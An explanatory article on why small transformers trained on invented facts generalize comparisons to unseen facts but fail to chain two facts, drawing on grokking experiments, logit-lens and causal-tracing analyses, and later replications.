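# Why transformers generalize comparisons to new facts but fail to chain two facts

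## What are the two tasks, and how differently do models generalize on them?

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, can sometimes combine two facts learned in training into a third without writing down any step in between. Researchers call this implicit reasoning, and it is easy to study in small models trained only on invented facts. These models can learn to tell which of two people is older, and they then answer correctly even for people whose ages never appeared in a comparison during training. They can also learn to chain two facts, for example to find the birth year of someone's wife. But they succeed only with facts that were used in other chains during training, and fail with facts they know just as well but saw only on their own.

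### How a transformer holds facts

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state. For example, S[5, Ann] is the hidden state at layer 5 for the token "Ann". With three input tokens and eight layers, the hidden states form a grid three columns wide and nine rows high, counting the input as layer 0.

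Information moves through this grid sideways and upwards. Attention, a part of each layer, moves it sideways by letting each column use information from the others. In the GPT family of models, a column can use information from earlier columns but not later ones. Given the input "Ann, teacher, employer", the column above "teacher" can combine "Ann" with "teacher", but it cannot use "employer". The rest of the layer processes each column separately. To make the prediction, an output layer turns the hidden state at the top of the last column into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

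A transformer's knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer does to a vector. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. A transformer stores the fact that Michelle was born in 1964 if weights somewhere in its layers turn a vector for "Michelle" and "born in" into a vector for "1964". In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, and a question passes through the layers once.

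At each training step, the model predicts the missing token in a few hundred examples, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely. After enough steps, most models score nearly perfectly on the training examples, but a model can do this by memorizing them one by one. Generalization is therefore measured on examples left out of training.

### Two rules for making new facts out of old ones

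An atomic fact is a single stored fact, such as (Ann, teacher, Boris), which means that Ann's teacher is Boris. An inferred fact follows from two atomic facts by a rule.

Composition means chaining two facts. For example, (Ann, teacher, Boris) and (Boris, employer, Carla) imply that the employer of Ann's teacher is Carla, written (Ann, teacher, employer, Carla). In general, (h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) imply (h, r1, r2, t), where h is the head entity, t is the tail entity, and r1 and r2 are relations. The middle entity, b, is called the bridge entity. It is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, but it does not appear in the question. Given "Ann, teacher, employer", the model has to recall Boris from memory to produce "Carla".

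In the comparison task, the model looks up the same attribute of two entities and compares the values. For example, (Ann, age, 7) and (Dan, age, 12) imply (age, Ann, Dan, younger). The model receives the attribute and both names, and must choose one of three labels, depending on whether the first value is smaller than, larger than or equal to the second. Each attribute has its own three labels, which for age might be "younger", "older" and "contemporary".

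Both tasks thus require the model to recall two facts and perform one operation on them. How hard a test is depends on how those two facts appeared in training. Suppose the training data state the ages of Ann, Dan, Eve, Finn and Gus, and include some age comparisons involving Ann, Dan and Gus but none involving Eve or Finn. The ages of Ann, Dan and Gus are then in-distribution (ID) facts, which appear in training both on their own and as ingredients of inferred facts. The ages of Eve and Finn are out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, which appear only on their own. In an ID test, the model must infer a fact that was left out of training but whose two ingredients are both ID facts, such as how Ann's age compares with Gus's. In the OOD test, it must compare Eve's age with Finn's. A model that passes the ID test has learned more than a list of answers. To pass the OOD test, it must also be able to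 apply the rule to any fact it knows, an ability researchers call systematicity.

Generalization also depends on how often the training data use each fact in an inference. The usual measure is the inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, which is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of ID atomic facts. At φ = 7.2, the average ID fact in a composition experiment is the first hop in about seven inferred facts and the second hop in about seven. In a comparison experiment, it appears in about fourteen comparisons.

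### The experiment

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue, Su and Sun, 2024) reports this contrast in small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts and tested on both rules. Earlier studies had mostly tested large language models that were already trained. Nobody can be sure which combinations of facts were in those models' training text, so a right answer may be recall, and a wrong one may mean that the model never knew the facts. Training on invented facts removes both doubts, because the experimenters know exactly which facts the model has seen and in which combinations.

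The model is a standard GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Every entity, relation, attribute value and label is a single token. Each training batch has 512 examples.

For the composition task, Wang and colleagues generated a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 outgoing links, each representing one relation to a randomly chosen entity. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused this method in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* and reported 40,000 atomic facts, split 95 to 5 into 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. For the comparison task, Wang and colleagues gave each of 1,000 entities 20 attributes and randomly assigned each attribute one of 20 ordered values. This produced 20,000 atomic facts, which they split 90 to 10.

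| | Composition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Relations or attributes | 200 relations, 20 per entity | 20 attributes, all 20 per entity |
| Atomic facts | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| ID facts and OOD facts | 38,000 and 2,000 | 18,000 and 2,000 |
| Inferred facts in training at φ = 7.2 | about 274,000 | about 130,000 |
| Share of all possible ID inferred facts | about 38% | about 0.8% |
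| Input | head, first relation, second relation | attribute, first entity, second entity |
| Possible answers | 2,000 entities | 3 labels |

The rows on inferred facts can be calculated from the design. In the composition task, each ID fact leads to an entity with about 19 ID facts, so there are some 722,000 possible ID chains, and a φ of 7.2 covers more than a third of them. In the comparison task, about 900 entities have an ID value for each attribute, which gives some 16 million ordered pairs across the 20 attributes, and the same φ covers less than 1% of them. At the same φ, then, both tasks give the model equal practice per fact, but composition training covers a much larger share of the possible questions.

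In both tasks the training set contains all the atomic facts, OOD ones included, together with a random portion of the inferred facts that follow from ID facts. The OOD test in both tasks uses inferred facts whose two ingredients are both OOD. (Later experiments on composition also mix the two, with one ID hop and one OOD hop.)

### Composition: late success on ID facts, none on OOD facts

At φ = 7.2, the composition model had fitted its training data by about step 14,000, answering more than 99% of both atomic facts and training chains correctly. Based on the batch and data sizes, that is about 23 passes through the data. Its best score on the ID test up to that point was 9.2%. Ordinary practice would suggest stopping there, and anyone who did would have concluded that the model had memorized its training chains and learned almost nothing about chaining.

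Wang and colleagues kept training the model after it had fit the training data. ID accuracy continued to rise and came close to 100% after about 700,000 steps, roughly 50 times as many as the model had needed to fit the data. Generalization that appears only after training has continued long past a perfect fit is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022 on small algorithmic puzzles, and Wang and colleagues believe they are the first to report it for reasoning over factual knowledge.

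OOD accuracy meanwhile stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps. By then the model had trained on each OOD fact individually more than 3,000 times. The failure can't be due to unlearned facts, because the near-perfect training score covers the OOD facts too. The model can output Ann's teacher and Boris's employer, but not the employer of Ann's teacher.

The answer is one of 2,000 entities, so blind guessing would be right about 0.05% of the time. A model that found the bridge entity and then picked at random among the 20 entities linked to it would score about 5%. Both rates are calculated from the task design, not measured. The early ID score of 9.2% is poor but far above chance. The OOD score of zero is lower than a model would get by completing the first hop correctly and guessing the second.

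Venuto and Venuto (2026) replicated the failure in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained a model of the same dimensions on a smaller, denser network with 200 entities, 20 relations and a φ of 12.6. With the original kind of training data, OOD accuracy again stayed near zero.

### What more practice, more data and larger models change

Wang and colleagues varied φ for composition from 3.6 to 18.0 while holding the number of entities at 2,000. Models generalized faster on the ID test at higher ratios. At φ = 18.0, where training contains about 95% of all possible ID chains, the model reached 96.7% on that test before it had finished fitting the training data. This qualifies the study's headline claim that transformers acquire implicit reasoning only through grokking, since generalization required a long delay at modest values of φ but hardly any at 18.0. OOD accuracy stayed at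 zero for every ratio.

Raising φ also enlarges the training set, so the speed-up might have come from the amount of data. Earlier accounts of grokking had proposed a critical data size at which models shift from memorizing to generalizing. To test this, Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 9.0 and compared networks of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The gap between the training and ID test curves, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. They concluded that the delay in generalization depends on the makeup of the data rather than the amount.

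*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) treats φ as a threshold and credits the 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues with showing that ID generalization sets in only above a ratio of about 5.4. But Wang and colleagues say that φ affects the speed of generalization and name no cut-off. Because training runs are finite, very slow generalization at a low ratio is also hard to distinguish from none. Whether a threshold exists matters for real data, which are much sparser than invented data. The 2026 paper cites a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-step questions. That figure comes from Roman Abramov and colleagues, who added facts until the ratio reached 6.25. Their model then generalized to new ID chains but still failed on chains of two OOD facts.

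Larger models did not help with OOD facts either. Wang, Yue and colleagues also trained models with 24 and 36 layers and wider vectors, at φ values of 5.4, 9.0 and 18.0. These models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved like the 8-layer model. However, the plots in the NeurIPS 2024 version of the study, *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, follow the larger models for only about 30,000 steps. The 2-million-step run used the 8-layer model and the 2,000-entity network, so the evidence that longer training does not help is much stronger for small models than for large ones.

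In two smaller checks, also on composition alone, stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls the weights towards zero, sped up ID generalization. Giving each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname that it shares with others, delayed ID generalization, and OOD accuracy still remained at zero.

For the comparison task, Wang and colleagues report results only for varying the ratio φ, from 3.6 to 12.6. A higher ratio again sped up generalization. They don't report how the number of entities or the size of the model affects comparison.

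### Comparison: both scores rise

On the comparison task, the same kind of model, at the same φ of 7.2, generalized to both ID and OOD facts. The improvement again came late, after the model had fitted its training data. Analysis of the trained model suggests that it has a circuit that looks up the two values in parallel, in the same layers.

Memorized answers cannot explain the OOD result, because the training data contain no comparison that uses either of the two facts needed for an OOD question. The model therefore cannot even get the answer by reversing a stored one, such as inferring that Ann is younger than Dan from "Dan is older than Ann".

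The model's accuracy on this task is harder to state because Wang and colleagues show it only as curves, without printing a figure. In the conference version, the plots for the four values of φ cover 500,000 steps, and their accuracy scale runs from 0.65 to 1.00 for both the ID and the OOD test. The scale's high starting point is a reason for caution, because a model can score well on this task without comparing anything.

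A model that always answers "older" would be right 47.5% of the time if all 20 values are equally likely and the test set is not balanced among the three answers. Two random values would then be equal 5% of the time, and the remaining 95% would split evenly between "younger" and "older". These rates are calculated from those assumptions and do not appear in the study.

Knowing one of the two values makes the comparison much easier to guess. If Ann's age is the seventh lowest of the 20 values, 13 values are higher and 6 are lower, so the best guess is that Ann is younger, which is right 13 times in 20. The same strategy is right 19 times in 20 for the lowest value and 10 times in 20 for the two middle values. The average over all 20 values is 14.5 in 20, or 72.5%.

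| Strategy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Composition: pick any entity | 0.05% |
| Composition: find the bridge entity, then guess among its 20 links | 5% |
| Comparison: always answer "older" | 47.5% |
| Comparison: know one value and make the best bet | 72.5% |

A model that retrieves one fact and ignores the other would score 72.5% on comparison but 5% on composition. An OOD score of 70% on comparison could therefore come from such a model, and only a score clearly above 72.5% shows that the model uses both facts. For the same reason, a gap in raw accuracy between the two tasks overstates the gap in skill. But there is also evidence of a difference from training, where OOD accuracy rises on comparison and does not rise at all on composition.

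On a test set with equal numbers of all three answers, always giving the same answer would score 33.3%, and the best guess from only one of the two values would score about 51%. Wang and colleagues describe such balancing only for a harder variant of the task. In that variant, they left the OOD entities' values out of training and included a random 3% of the comparisons between entities with stated values and entities without. To compare Eve with Finn, a model would have to use clues such as Eve being younger than Ann, who is 7, and Finn being older than Dan, who is 12. The training set had 563,000 facts: 18,000 atomic facts, 437,000 comparisons between entities with stated values and 108,000 mixed ones. The trained transformer got 99.3% of the balanced test right. When asked directly, it also gave the correct value for most of the entities whose values were missing from the training set.

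That number shows how precisely a small transformer can learn to compare stored values, and it is far higher than a model could reach by guessing or using only one value. It cannot replace the missing figure for the basic task, because in the harder variant the entities with withheld values still appear in training comparisons on the same attribute, whereas an OOD fact in the basic task appears in none.

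### What "unseen" means in these tests

"Out-of-distribution" here means only that the model has not trained on any inferred facts derived from the atomic facts used in the test. It has seen all of those atomic facts in training, thousands of times in the longest runs.

The split is over facts, not entities. Each entity in the comparison task has 20 attributes, and each of its 20 facts had a one in ten chance of being put in the OOD set, so a typical entity has about 18 ID facts and 2 OOD facts. The chance that all 20 of an entity's facts are OOD is 1 in 10^20. If Eve's age is an OOD fact, her height, weight and income are probably ID facts, and at φ = 7.2 she will have appeared in about 250 training comparisons across her ID attributes. Age is just as familiar, since about 900 other entities have been compared on it. An OOD question is new only because it compares an entity on an attribute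 that it was never compared on in training.

The model can't learn Eve's age from those 250 comparisons, because the values are random and her height carries no information about her age. The comparisons may still help by giving the model a lot of practice handling the token "Eve" in comparisons rather than in plain statements of fact. The experiment cannot show how much of the OOD success depends on this practice.

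In composition, as in comparison, the entities are familiar from training. About 19 of Boris's 20 links are ID facts, so he has been the bridge in many training chains, even if the fact about his employer has never been part of one. The model has also trained on chains that start with Ann and on chains whose second relation is "employer". It still fails, so unfamiliar entities cannot explain why composition fails where comparison succeeds.

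A stricter test would also keep the entities apart. *DiscoLoop* (2026), a later study of multi-hop reasoning, does this for composition with two networks of facts that share no entities. The model trains on atomic facts from both networks but on chains from only one, and the OOD test uses chains from the other. The comparison task of Wang and colleagues has no such test. All its OOD comparisons involve entities that almost certainly appeared in many training comparisons on other attributes, so the result is about new facts on familiar entities.

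## How does a trained model answer a comparison it has never seen?

To compare Eve's age with Finn's, the model has to recall two values and work out which is smaller in one pass through its eight layers. Wang and colleagues examined the hidden states of a trained model and found that the lower layers look up both values at the same time, each in the column of its own entity, and the upper layers then compare them. This would explain why comparison also works on OOD facts, if the model keeps one copy of each fact in the layers where it looks up values for every comparison.

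### Two tools for looking inside

The logit lens reads a hidden state as a word. It takes a vector from anywhere in the grid, applies the same final rescaling that the top vector gets, and passes the result through the model's output layer. If "5" gets the highest score for S[5, Eve], that state encodes the value 5. This can work because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of building a new one, so vectors halfway up often resemble those at the top.

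The resemblance is sometimes too weak for the logit lens to work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and warns that different layers may represent the same feature in different ways. A value that the lens shows clearly is almost certainly in the vector, but the lens may miss a value that is there in another form.

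A hidden state can also encode a value that the model never uses. Causal tracing therefore changes one state and checks whether the answer changes, which takes three runs. Suppose Eve is 5 and Finn is 14, so the right answer to "age, Eve, Finn" is "younger".

1. In the normal run, the model answers the question and the researchers record all its hidden states.
2. In the perturbed run, they replace one token with another of the same kind that leads to a different answer. If they replace "Eve" with "Ivo", who is 18, the answer becomes "older". They record the hidden states again.
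3. In the intervention, they run the original question once more but overwrite one state, such as S[5, Eve], with the state from the same place in the perturbed run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If the model no longer answers "younger", its original answer depended on the overwritten state. The researchers repeat this with many questions, and the causal strength of the connection is the share of questions on which the answer changes. The researchers can also measure the effect on another hidden state by checking whether its top word changes. Wang and colleagues used 300 training questions for composition, and they say they analyzed comparison similarly.

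Some earlier studies corrupted the input with random noise instead of replacing a token. Noise can produce vectors unlike any the model processed in training, whereas "Ivo" is as ordinary an input as "Eve". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens and gives tentative evidence that some other kinds of corruption make models behave abnormally.

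### One comparison, layer by layer

The comparison circuit consists of a few states in the grid. For "age, Eve, Finn", they would encode the following:

| | "age" column | "Eve" column | "Finn" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (input) | age | Eve | Finn |
| Layer 5 | | 5 | 14 |
| Layer 7 | younger, contemporary, older | | |
| Layer 8 (output) | | | younger |

The model also computes the states in the empty cells, but Wang and colleagues either left them out of the circuit or did not single them out.

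The "age" column comes first, so it cannot use information from either name, but it can prepare the possible answers. At S[7, age], the logit lens shows the three age labels. For a question about height, it would show the three height labels.

In the "Eve" column, attention brings in "age" from the previous column. The lower layers map this entity and attribute to Eve's age, so S[5, Eve] encodes 5. The same layers map "Finn" and "age" to 14 at S[5, Finn]. Each layer applies the same weights in every column, so the weights that store Finn's age would work just as well if his name came first.

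The model produces its answer at the top of the last column, so the "Finn" column does more than look up a value. In the upper layers, attention brings in the 5 from the "Eve" column, and the model compares it with 14. The model then uses the result to choose "younger" from the labels in the "age" column. The state S[7, age] can affect the answer only through the last layer, so at least part of this choice happens there. If a researcher replaced S[7, age] with the matching state from a question about height, the answer should change from "younger" to "shorter". This is a prediction from the circuit, because the published causal strengths measure only how often the answer changes, not what it changes to.

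Wang and colleagues locate the comparing step between layers 5 and 8 but do not analyze it further. Its result must depend on which value came first, because "age, Finn, Eve" has the opposite answer, but it need not depend on whose values they are. The upper layers can learn from the ages of Ann, Dan and Gus that 5 is less than 14, and then apply this to Eve and Finn. For this to work, the upper layers must receive Eve's 5 in much the same form as anyone else's 5.

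The two lookups are parallel if neither needs the result of the other. The model's design guarantees this for the first entity, because the "Eve" column cannot use information from the "Finn" column. The "Finn" column can use information from the "Eve" column, so Wang and colleagues tested the second entity's lookup by overwriting states in layers 0 to 4 and checking whether the top word at S[5, e2] changed, where e1 and e2 stand for the first and second entity. After grokking, the top word there did not depend on e1. In the example, replacing Eve with Ivo would change the value in the first column from 5 to 18, but the second column would still encode 14. Some information about Eve may still reach the "Finn" column by layer 5, since the test detects only changes in the top word.

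### Why the order of the tokens matters

Each entity column can look up its own value only because the attribute comes first. The "Eve" column has access to "age" and "Eve", which is enough to find 5, and the "Finn" column likewise has access to "age" and "Finn".

The model could not use this circuit if the attribute came last, as in "Eve, Finn, age". Wang and colleagues report no test of that order, so the explanation here is inferred from how attention works. The "Eve" and "Finn" columns would have no information about which attribute to look up. The model could do both lookups in the "age" column, the only one with access to all three tokens. That column would have to find both ages in the same layers and hold them in one vector, or find one after the other. A lookup in the upper layers would need a copy of the facts there, which is the same difficulty composition faces.

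Alternatively, each entity column could look up all 20 of its entity's values in advance, and the "age" column could then select the two ages. A vector of 768 numbers has room for 20 values, and the lookups would still run in parallel in the lower layers. So putting the attribute last would make the task harder, but it would not necessarily stop the model from generalizing to OOD facts. Putting the attribute in the middle should matter less, because in "Eve, age, Finn" the "age" column could look up Eve's age while the "Finn" column looked up Finn's.

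Token order also affects what the model can carry over from plain facts to comparisons. Wang and colleagues write an atomic fact as entity, attribute, value. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate comparison experiment and gives its token sequences, which put the entity first in atomic facts and the attribute first in comparison questions. With these orders, the model learns from atomic facts to output Eve's age from the column above "age", but in a comparison it has to find the same value in the column above "Eve".

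The weights are the same in every column, so one stored fact can serve both purposes, provided that "Eve" and "age" combine into a similar enough vector in either order. The model can learn to match the two orders from ID facts, which appear in both plain statements and comparisons. For an OOD fact, training includes only the plain statement, so the match has to carry over from other facts, and the model's success on OOD comparisons implies that it does.

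### How the circuit forms

The full circuit forms only after the model first fits its training data. Wang and colleagues repeated their measurements on copies of the model saved at different points in training, starting when training accuracy levelled off.

At each point, they used the logit lens to rank all tokens at S[5, e1] and S[5, e2] and recorded the ranks of the correct values. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so a value in first place counts as 1 and a value in fourth place counts as a quarter. The scores rose gradually during grokking, as the two values became readable. At S[7, a], the state above the attribute, they counted how many of the three correct labels were among the top three tokens, and these labels were readable throughout.

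Causal tracing showed that the connection from S[7, a] to the answer grew much stronger during grokking, even though the labels had been readable there from the start. The model encoded the labels early but only later came to rely on them. It makes sense that the labels appear early, because every training comparison on age has one of the same three answers, and narrowing the vocabulary to those three helps a model that memorizes answers as much as one that compares values.

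The connection from S[5, e1] to the answer also grew much stronger. The circuit requires this because the answer must come to depend on the first entity's value, which forms outside the answer's own column. This change and the rising scores for the two values suggest that the model at first answers training comparisons mostly from memory, and later retrieves the ages and compares them. When it answers from memory, it goes straight from "age, Ann, Dan" to "younger" without using either age.

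Wang and colleagues suggest that training replaces memorization, even though it already gives the right answers, because comparing values requires less storage. They develop this explanation for composition and extend it to comparison. A model that memorizes has to store every training comparison as well as the atomic facts, which makes about 150,000 items at φ = 7.2. A model that compares values needs only the 20,000 atomic facts and a comparing step that works for any pair of the 20 values. Over a long run, weight decay and the optimizer's tendency towards simpler solutions favor the method that stores less. Counting items somewhat overstates the difference, because a comparison's label, which is one of three, takes less room to store than a fact's value, which is one of 20. But the difference grows with φ, which fits the finding that models generalize faster at higher φ.

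Wang and colleagues found the same circuit in a model trained on the harder variant of the task, which withheld the OOD entities' values. During grokking, the model became steadily better at outputting those values.

### One copy of each fact, or more?

According to Wang and colleagues, plain training stores Eve's age in the lower layers because the model must be able to complete "Eve, age". Comparisons look up ages in the same layers, so the model can compare Eve's age without extra practice, and it retrieves OOD facts the same way as ID facts. In composition, however, the second lookup happens in the upper layers, where an OOD fact may be missing.

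In the experiments, the model retrieved the two values in parallel. By layer 5, each entity's column encodes its value, and the second value does not depend on the first entity. The paper says this suggests that the facts are "stored solely in the lower layers", with no second copy higher up, but the experiments did not measure that directly.

Even the measured part may not cover OOD facts directly. For composition, Wang and colleagues say they traced training questions, which contain only ID facts. They report no separate tracing of OOD comparisons. Pengmei and colleagues did trace OOD comparisons, in a 12-layer model that has to name the entity with the highest or lowest value among three or more. The states that mattered most for the answer were in layers 1 to 7, and the effect faded in the layers above. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the final answer from the hidden states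 at each layer. The classifiers did poorly on the early layers and best near the output.

Both results involve entities that had never appeared in a training comparison, and both fit a model that retrieves values early and compares them later. But they are less precise than the evidence from the 8-layer model, because layers 1 to 7 make up more than half of the larger model, and Pengmei and colleagues do not report whether the value in one entity's column depends on the other entities.

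Causal tracing is also badly suited to finding a second copy of the facts. The state S[5, Eve] may contain Eve's name as well as her age, and the upper layers might use the name to look up her age again in that second copy. Replacing S[5, Eve] with the state for Ivo would change both the name and the age, so the answer would change whether or not the second lookup existed. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to change the age in S[5, Eve] without changing the name.

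In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a related problem with copying a perturbed state into a normal run, as Wang and colleagues do. This method finds the states that are necessary for the answer. But if either of two components is enough to produce the answer, replacing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time finds neither. Copying a normal state into a perturbed run would reveal both, because either one can restore the answer. The weak connections that Wang and colleagues pruned from their circuits could therefore include backups that matter only when the main route fails.

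Hidden states also do not show where the weights store a fact. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. The paper instead copies weights from one model into another of the same design while keeping the input fixed. It uses this method to study how language models follow instructions, but the method would suit stored facts too. For example, researchers could continue training a copy of the comparison model on plain statements until it gave Eve's age as 16 instead of 5. They could then copy only its lower layers into the original model and check whether the original now judged Eve older than Finn, who is 14.

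*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* provides some evidence on where a model looks up atomic facts. In a composition model of the same size, a single linear formula could predict the final hidden state for these facts almost perfectly from the hidden state at layer 5, even for facts that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. A lookup among thousands of unrelated facts is not linear, so the lower layers must already have retrieved the answer, and the upper layers convert it into a form that the output layer can use.

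This is evidence that the lower layers store the facts, but it does not rule out a second copy in the upper layers. The upper layers of that same model look up facts when they process a chain. A test on plain facts cannot detect this, because a plain fact gives the upper layers nothing to look up. The upper layers of a comparison model could in principle also hold facts that are rarely or never used.

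The efficiency argument makes a full second copy unlikely. The copy would store up to 20,000 facts a second time without correcting any training answers, and weight decay would tend to erase it. This reasoning is plausible but indirect, because it rests on a general tendency of training rather than an inspection of the upper layers.

The explanation of OOD success requires only that plain training stores each fact where comparisons retrieve it. It would still hold if the model kept an extra copy of the ID facts in higher layers, as long as comparisons didn't need that copy.

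In the harder variant, the model could learn the withheld values only from comparisons, yet it could state most of them as plain facts. This also supports the weaker claim, because it is hard to explain unless comparisons and plain questions draw on the same stored facts, at least for most entities.

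## Why does the same kind of model fail to chain two facts?

The second lookup in a chain depends on the result of the first, unlike in a comparison. To find the employer of Ann's teacher, the model must first identify the teacher, Boris, and by then the computation has already passed the layers where plain training stores facts. The second lookup therefore needs another copy of the fact in a later layer, and training creates that copy only for facts that have been used as a second hop.

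### One chain, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing on composition too, in a model trained at φ = 9.0. For "Ann, teacher, employer", the circuit they found would contain these states:

| | "Ann" column | "teacher" column | "employer" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (input) | Ann | teacher | employer |
| Layer 5 | | Boris | employer |
| Layer 8 (output) | | | Carla |

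In the lower layers, attention brings "Ann" into the "teacher" column, and the model looks up her teacher, so S[5, teacher] encodes Boris. The model can't look up his employer yet, because his name hasn't reached the "employer" column. At layer 5 that column still encodes "employer", and after grokking, changing "Ann" or "teacher" in the input does not affect this. In the upper layers, attention brings Boris into the "employer" column, and the model looks up his employer there.

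*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* confirms the timing with a different intervention. The researchers stopped the last column from using the column before it, in three neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy on chains to nearly zero, while doing it in lower layers had almost no effect.

The second hop takes long training to learn. When the model first fits its training data, S[5, teacher] already encodes Boris, but this state has very little effect on the answer. Its effect grows strongly during grokking, and "employer" becomes easier to read at S[5, employer]. Wang and colleagues infer that at first the model answers most training chains from memory, without using the bridge entity.

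Boris appears early because plain facts also train the first hop. The "Ann" and "teacher" columns cannot use "employer", so they hold exactly the same states whether or not it follows. Training the model to output Boris from the "teacher" column for the plain fact "Ann, teacher" therefore also prepares the first hop of every chain that starts with those two tokens. The second hop has no such overlap with a plain fact, because Boris is an input token in "Boris, employer" but exists in the chain only as a vector halfway up the "teacher" column.

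### Why training copies some facts and not others

Plain training stores Boris's employer in the lower layers, but the question passes through them only once. The upper layers therefore need the fact in their own weights.

Wang and colleagues reuse their efficiency argument about comparison to explain why such copies form. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorizes must store about 314,000 atomic facts and training chains. A model that chains facts stores each atomic fact once in the lower layers, and again in the upper layers if it has served as a second hop. It therefore stores at most 78,000 items, with 40,000 in the lower layers and 38,000 in the upper layers. At φ = 18.0, the memorizing model would have to store about 724,000 items, while the chaining model would still store at most 78,000. Weight decay therefore favors chaining more strongly at higher φ.

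The same pressure discourages storing a second copy of OOD facts. No training chain uses these facts, so copying them into the upper layers would take up storage without correcting any training answers. Even after 2 million steps, training favors storing Boris's employer twice no more than it did at the start.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested the two-copy idea by measuring how much a model can learn. Earlier research had found that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits of factual information per weight. Remembering which of 1,000 people is Bob's boss takes about 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000. Storing that fact twice takes about 20 bits, so a model of a given size that has to store each fact twice can learn only about half as many facts.

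Researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million weights on questions about 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. They then estimated how much information each model held under three assumptions: that it stored each fact once, stored each fact twice, or stored every two-hop answer separately. For models that answered two-hop questions directly, storing each fact twice fitted the limit of 2 bits per weight far better than the alternatives. For models that wrote out the intermediate person first, the results suggested that each fact was stored once.

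This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on reading hidden states, but it is not very precise. On single facts, the models reached only about 1.6 bits per weight. Johnston and colleagues also trained classifiers to find the intermediate person in the hidden states, but the results did not clearly distinguish the models that generalized from those that memorized. Their measurements support the idea of a second copy but don't show where it is.

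### Only the second hop fails

The original OOD test used chains of two OOD facts, so it could not show which hop caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same design, with 2,000 entities and a φ of 7.2, but also tested chains with one ID fact and one OOD fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the test in a run of 3.5 million steps. With batches eight times as large, that run processed about 14 times as many examples as the longest run by Wang and colleagues. The table gives its results, which follow the same pattern as the earlier ones.

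| First hop | Second hop | When the model generalizes | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | After it has fitted the training data | about 100% |
| OOD | ID | Later still | over 80% |
| ID | OOD | Never | near 0% |
| OOD | OOD | Never | near 0% |

However, an OOD fact differs from an ID fact both in never having been a second hop and in never having been part of a chain at all. To separate these differences, Ye and colleagues also chose some ID facts and removed only the training chains in which those facts came second, so the facts still appeared as first hops. The model then failed on test chains that needed those facts as second hops, while its accuracy on other chains was unaffected. The result was the same whether or not training included the plain facts.

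This is the strongest behavioral evidence for the two-copy argument. The model had learned to chain, knew the removed facts, and had used them in chains, but it could not use them as the second fact. The requirement applies to each fact separately. At an early checkpoint, the model was also more accurate on chains whose second fact had appeared second more often in training.

The ordinary ID test hides this requirement because almost every ID fact meets it. At φ = 7.2, random selection should leave only about 30 of the 38,000 ID facts without any training chain in which they come second. (This figure follows from the design of the data; neither study reports it.)

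Longer chains show the same limit. Ye and colleagues trained a model on chains of three facts and tested all eight combinations of ID and OOD facts. The model improved significantly on only two combinations, the one where all three facts were ID and the one where only the first was OOD.

### Why an OOD first hop can work

OOD first hops take much longer to work than ID chains, even though a plain fact and a chain share their first two columns. After ID chains worked but before OOD first hops did, Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge entity at layer 5 with the logit lens for 81% of OOD facts, compared with 99% of ID facts. So the lower layers had usually retrieved Boris, but the upper layers could not yet use that result.

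The form of the vector changed later. Many facts lead to Boris, and at first each produced a somewhat different vector for him. Ye and colleagues measured how closely the directions of these vectors agreed. The vectors from ID facts became more closely aligned as the model began to answer new ID chains. The vectors from OOD facts aligned with them later, as accuracy on OOD first hops rose.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests how much this agreement matters by swapping vectors, a method called entity patching. Suppose Hal's neighbor is also Boris. The experiment would run the model on "Ann, teacher, employer" but replace S[5, teacher] with the layer-5 state above "neighbor" in "Hal, neighbor". If the upper layers treat both vectors as Boris, the answer should still be Carla.

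Early in training, the answer was rarely correct after these swaps. Swaps using vectors from ID facts then succeeded more often as accuracy on new ID chains rose. Swaps using vectors from OOD facts improved later, as accuracy rose on chains with an OOD first hop. Accuracy dropped when the researchers inserted random noise instead, so the model was not ignoring the state they replaced.

The agreement depends on the training data. Ye and colleagues varied the share of atomic facts that were ID, and the model learned to answer chains with OOD first hops at 80% but not at 50% or 30%. It also failed on these chains when training left out the plain statements of ID facts. They therefore call success on OOD first hops illusory, a side effect of similarity to ID facts. That seems too harsh, since the model answers chains whose first fact it has never seen in a chain. But the ability is clearly more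 fragile than the table suggests.

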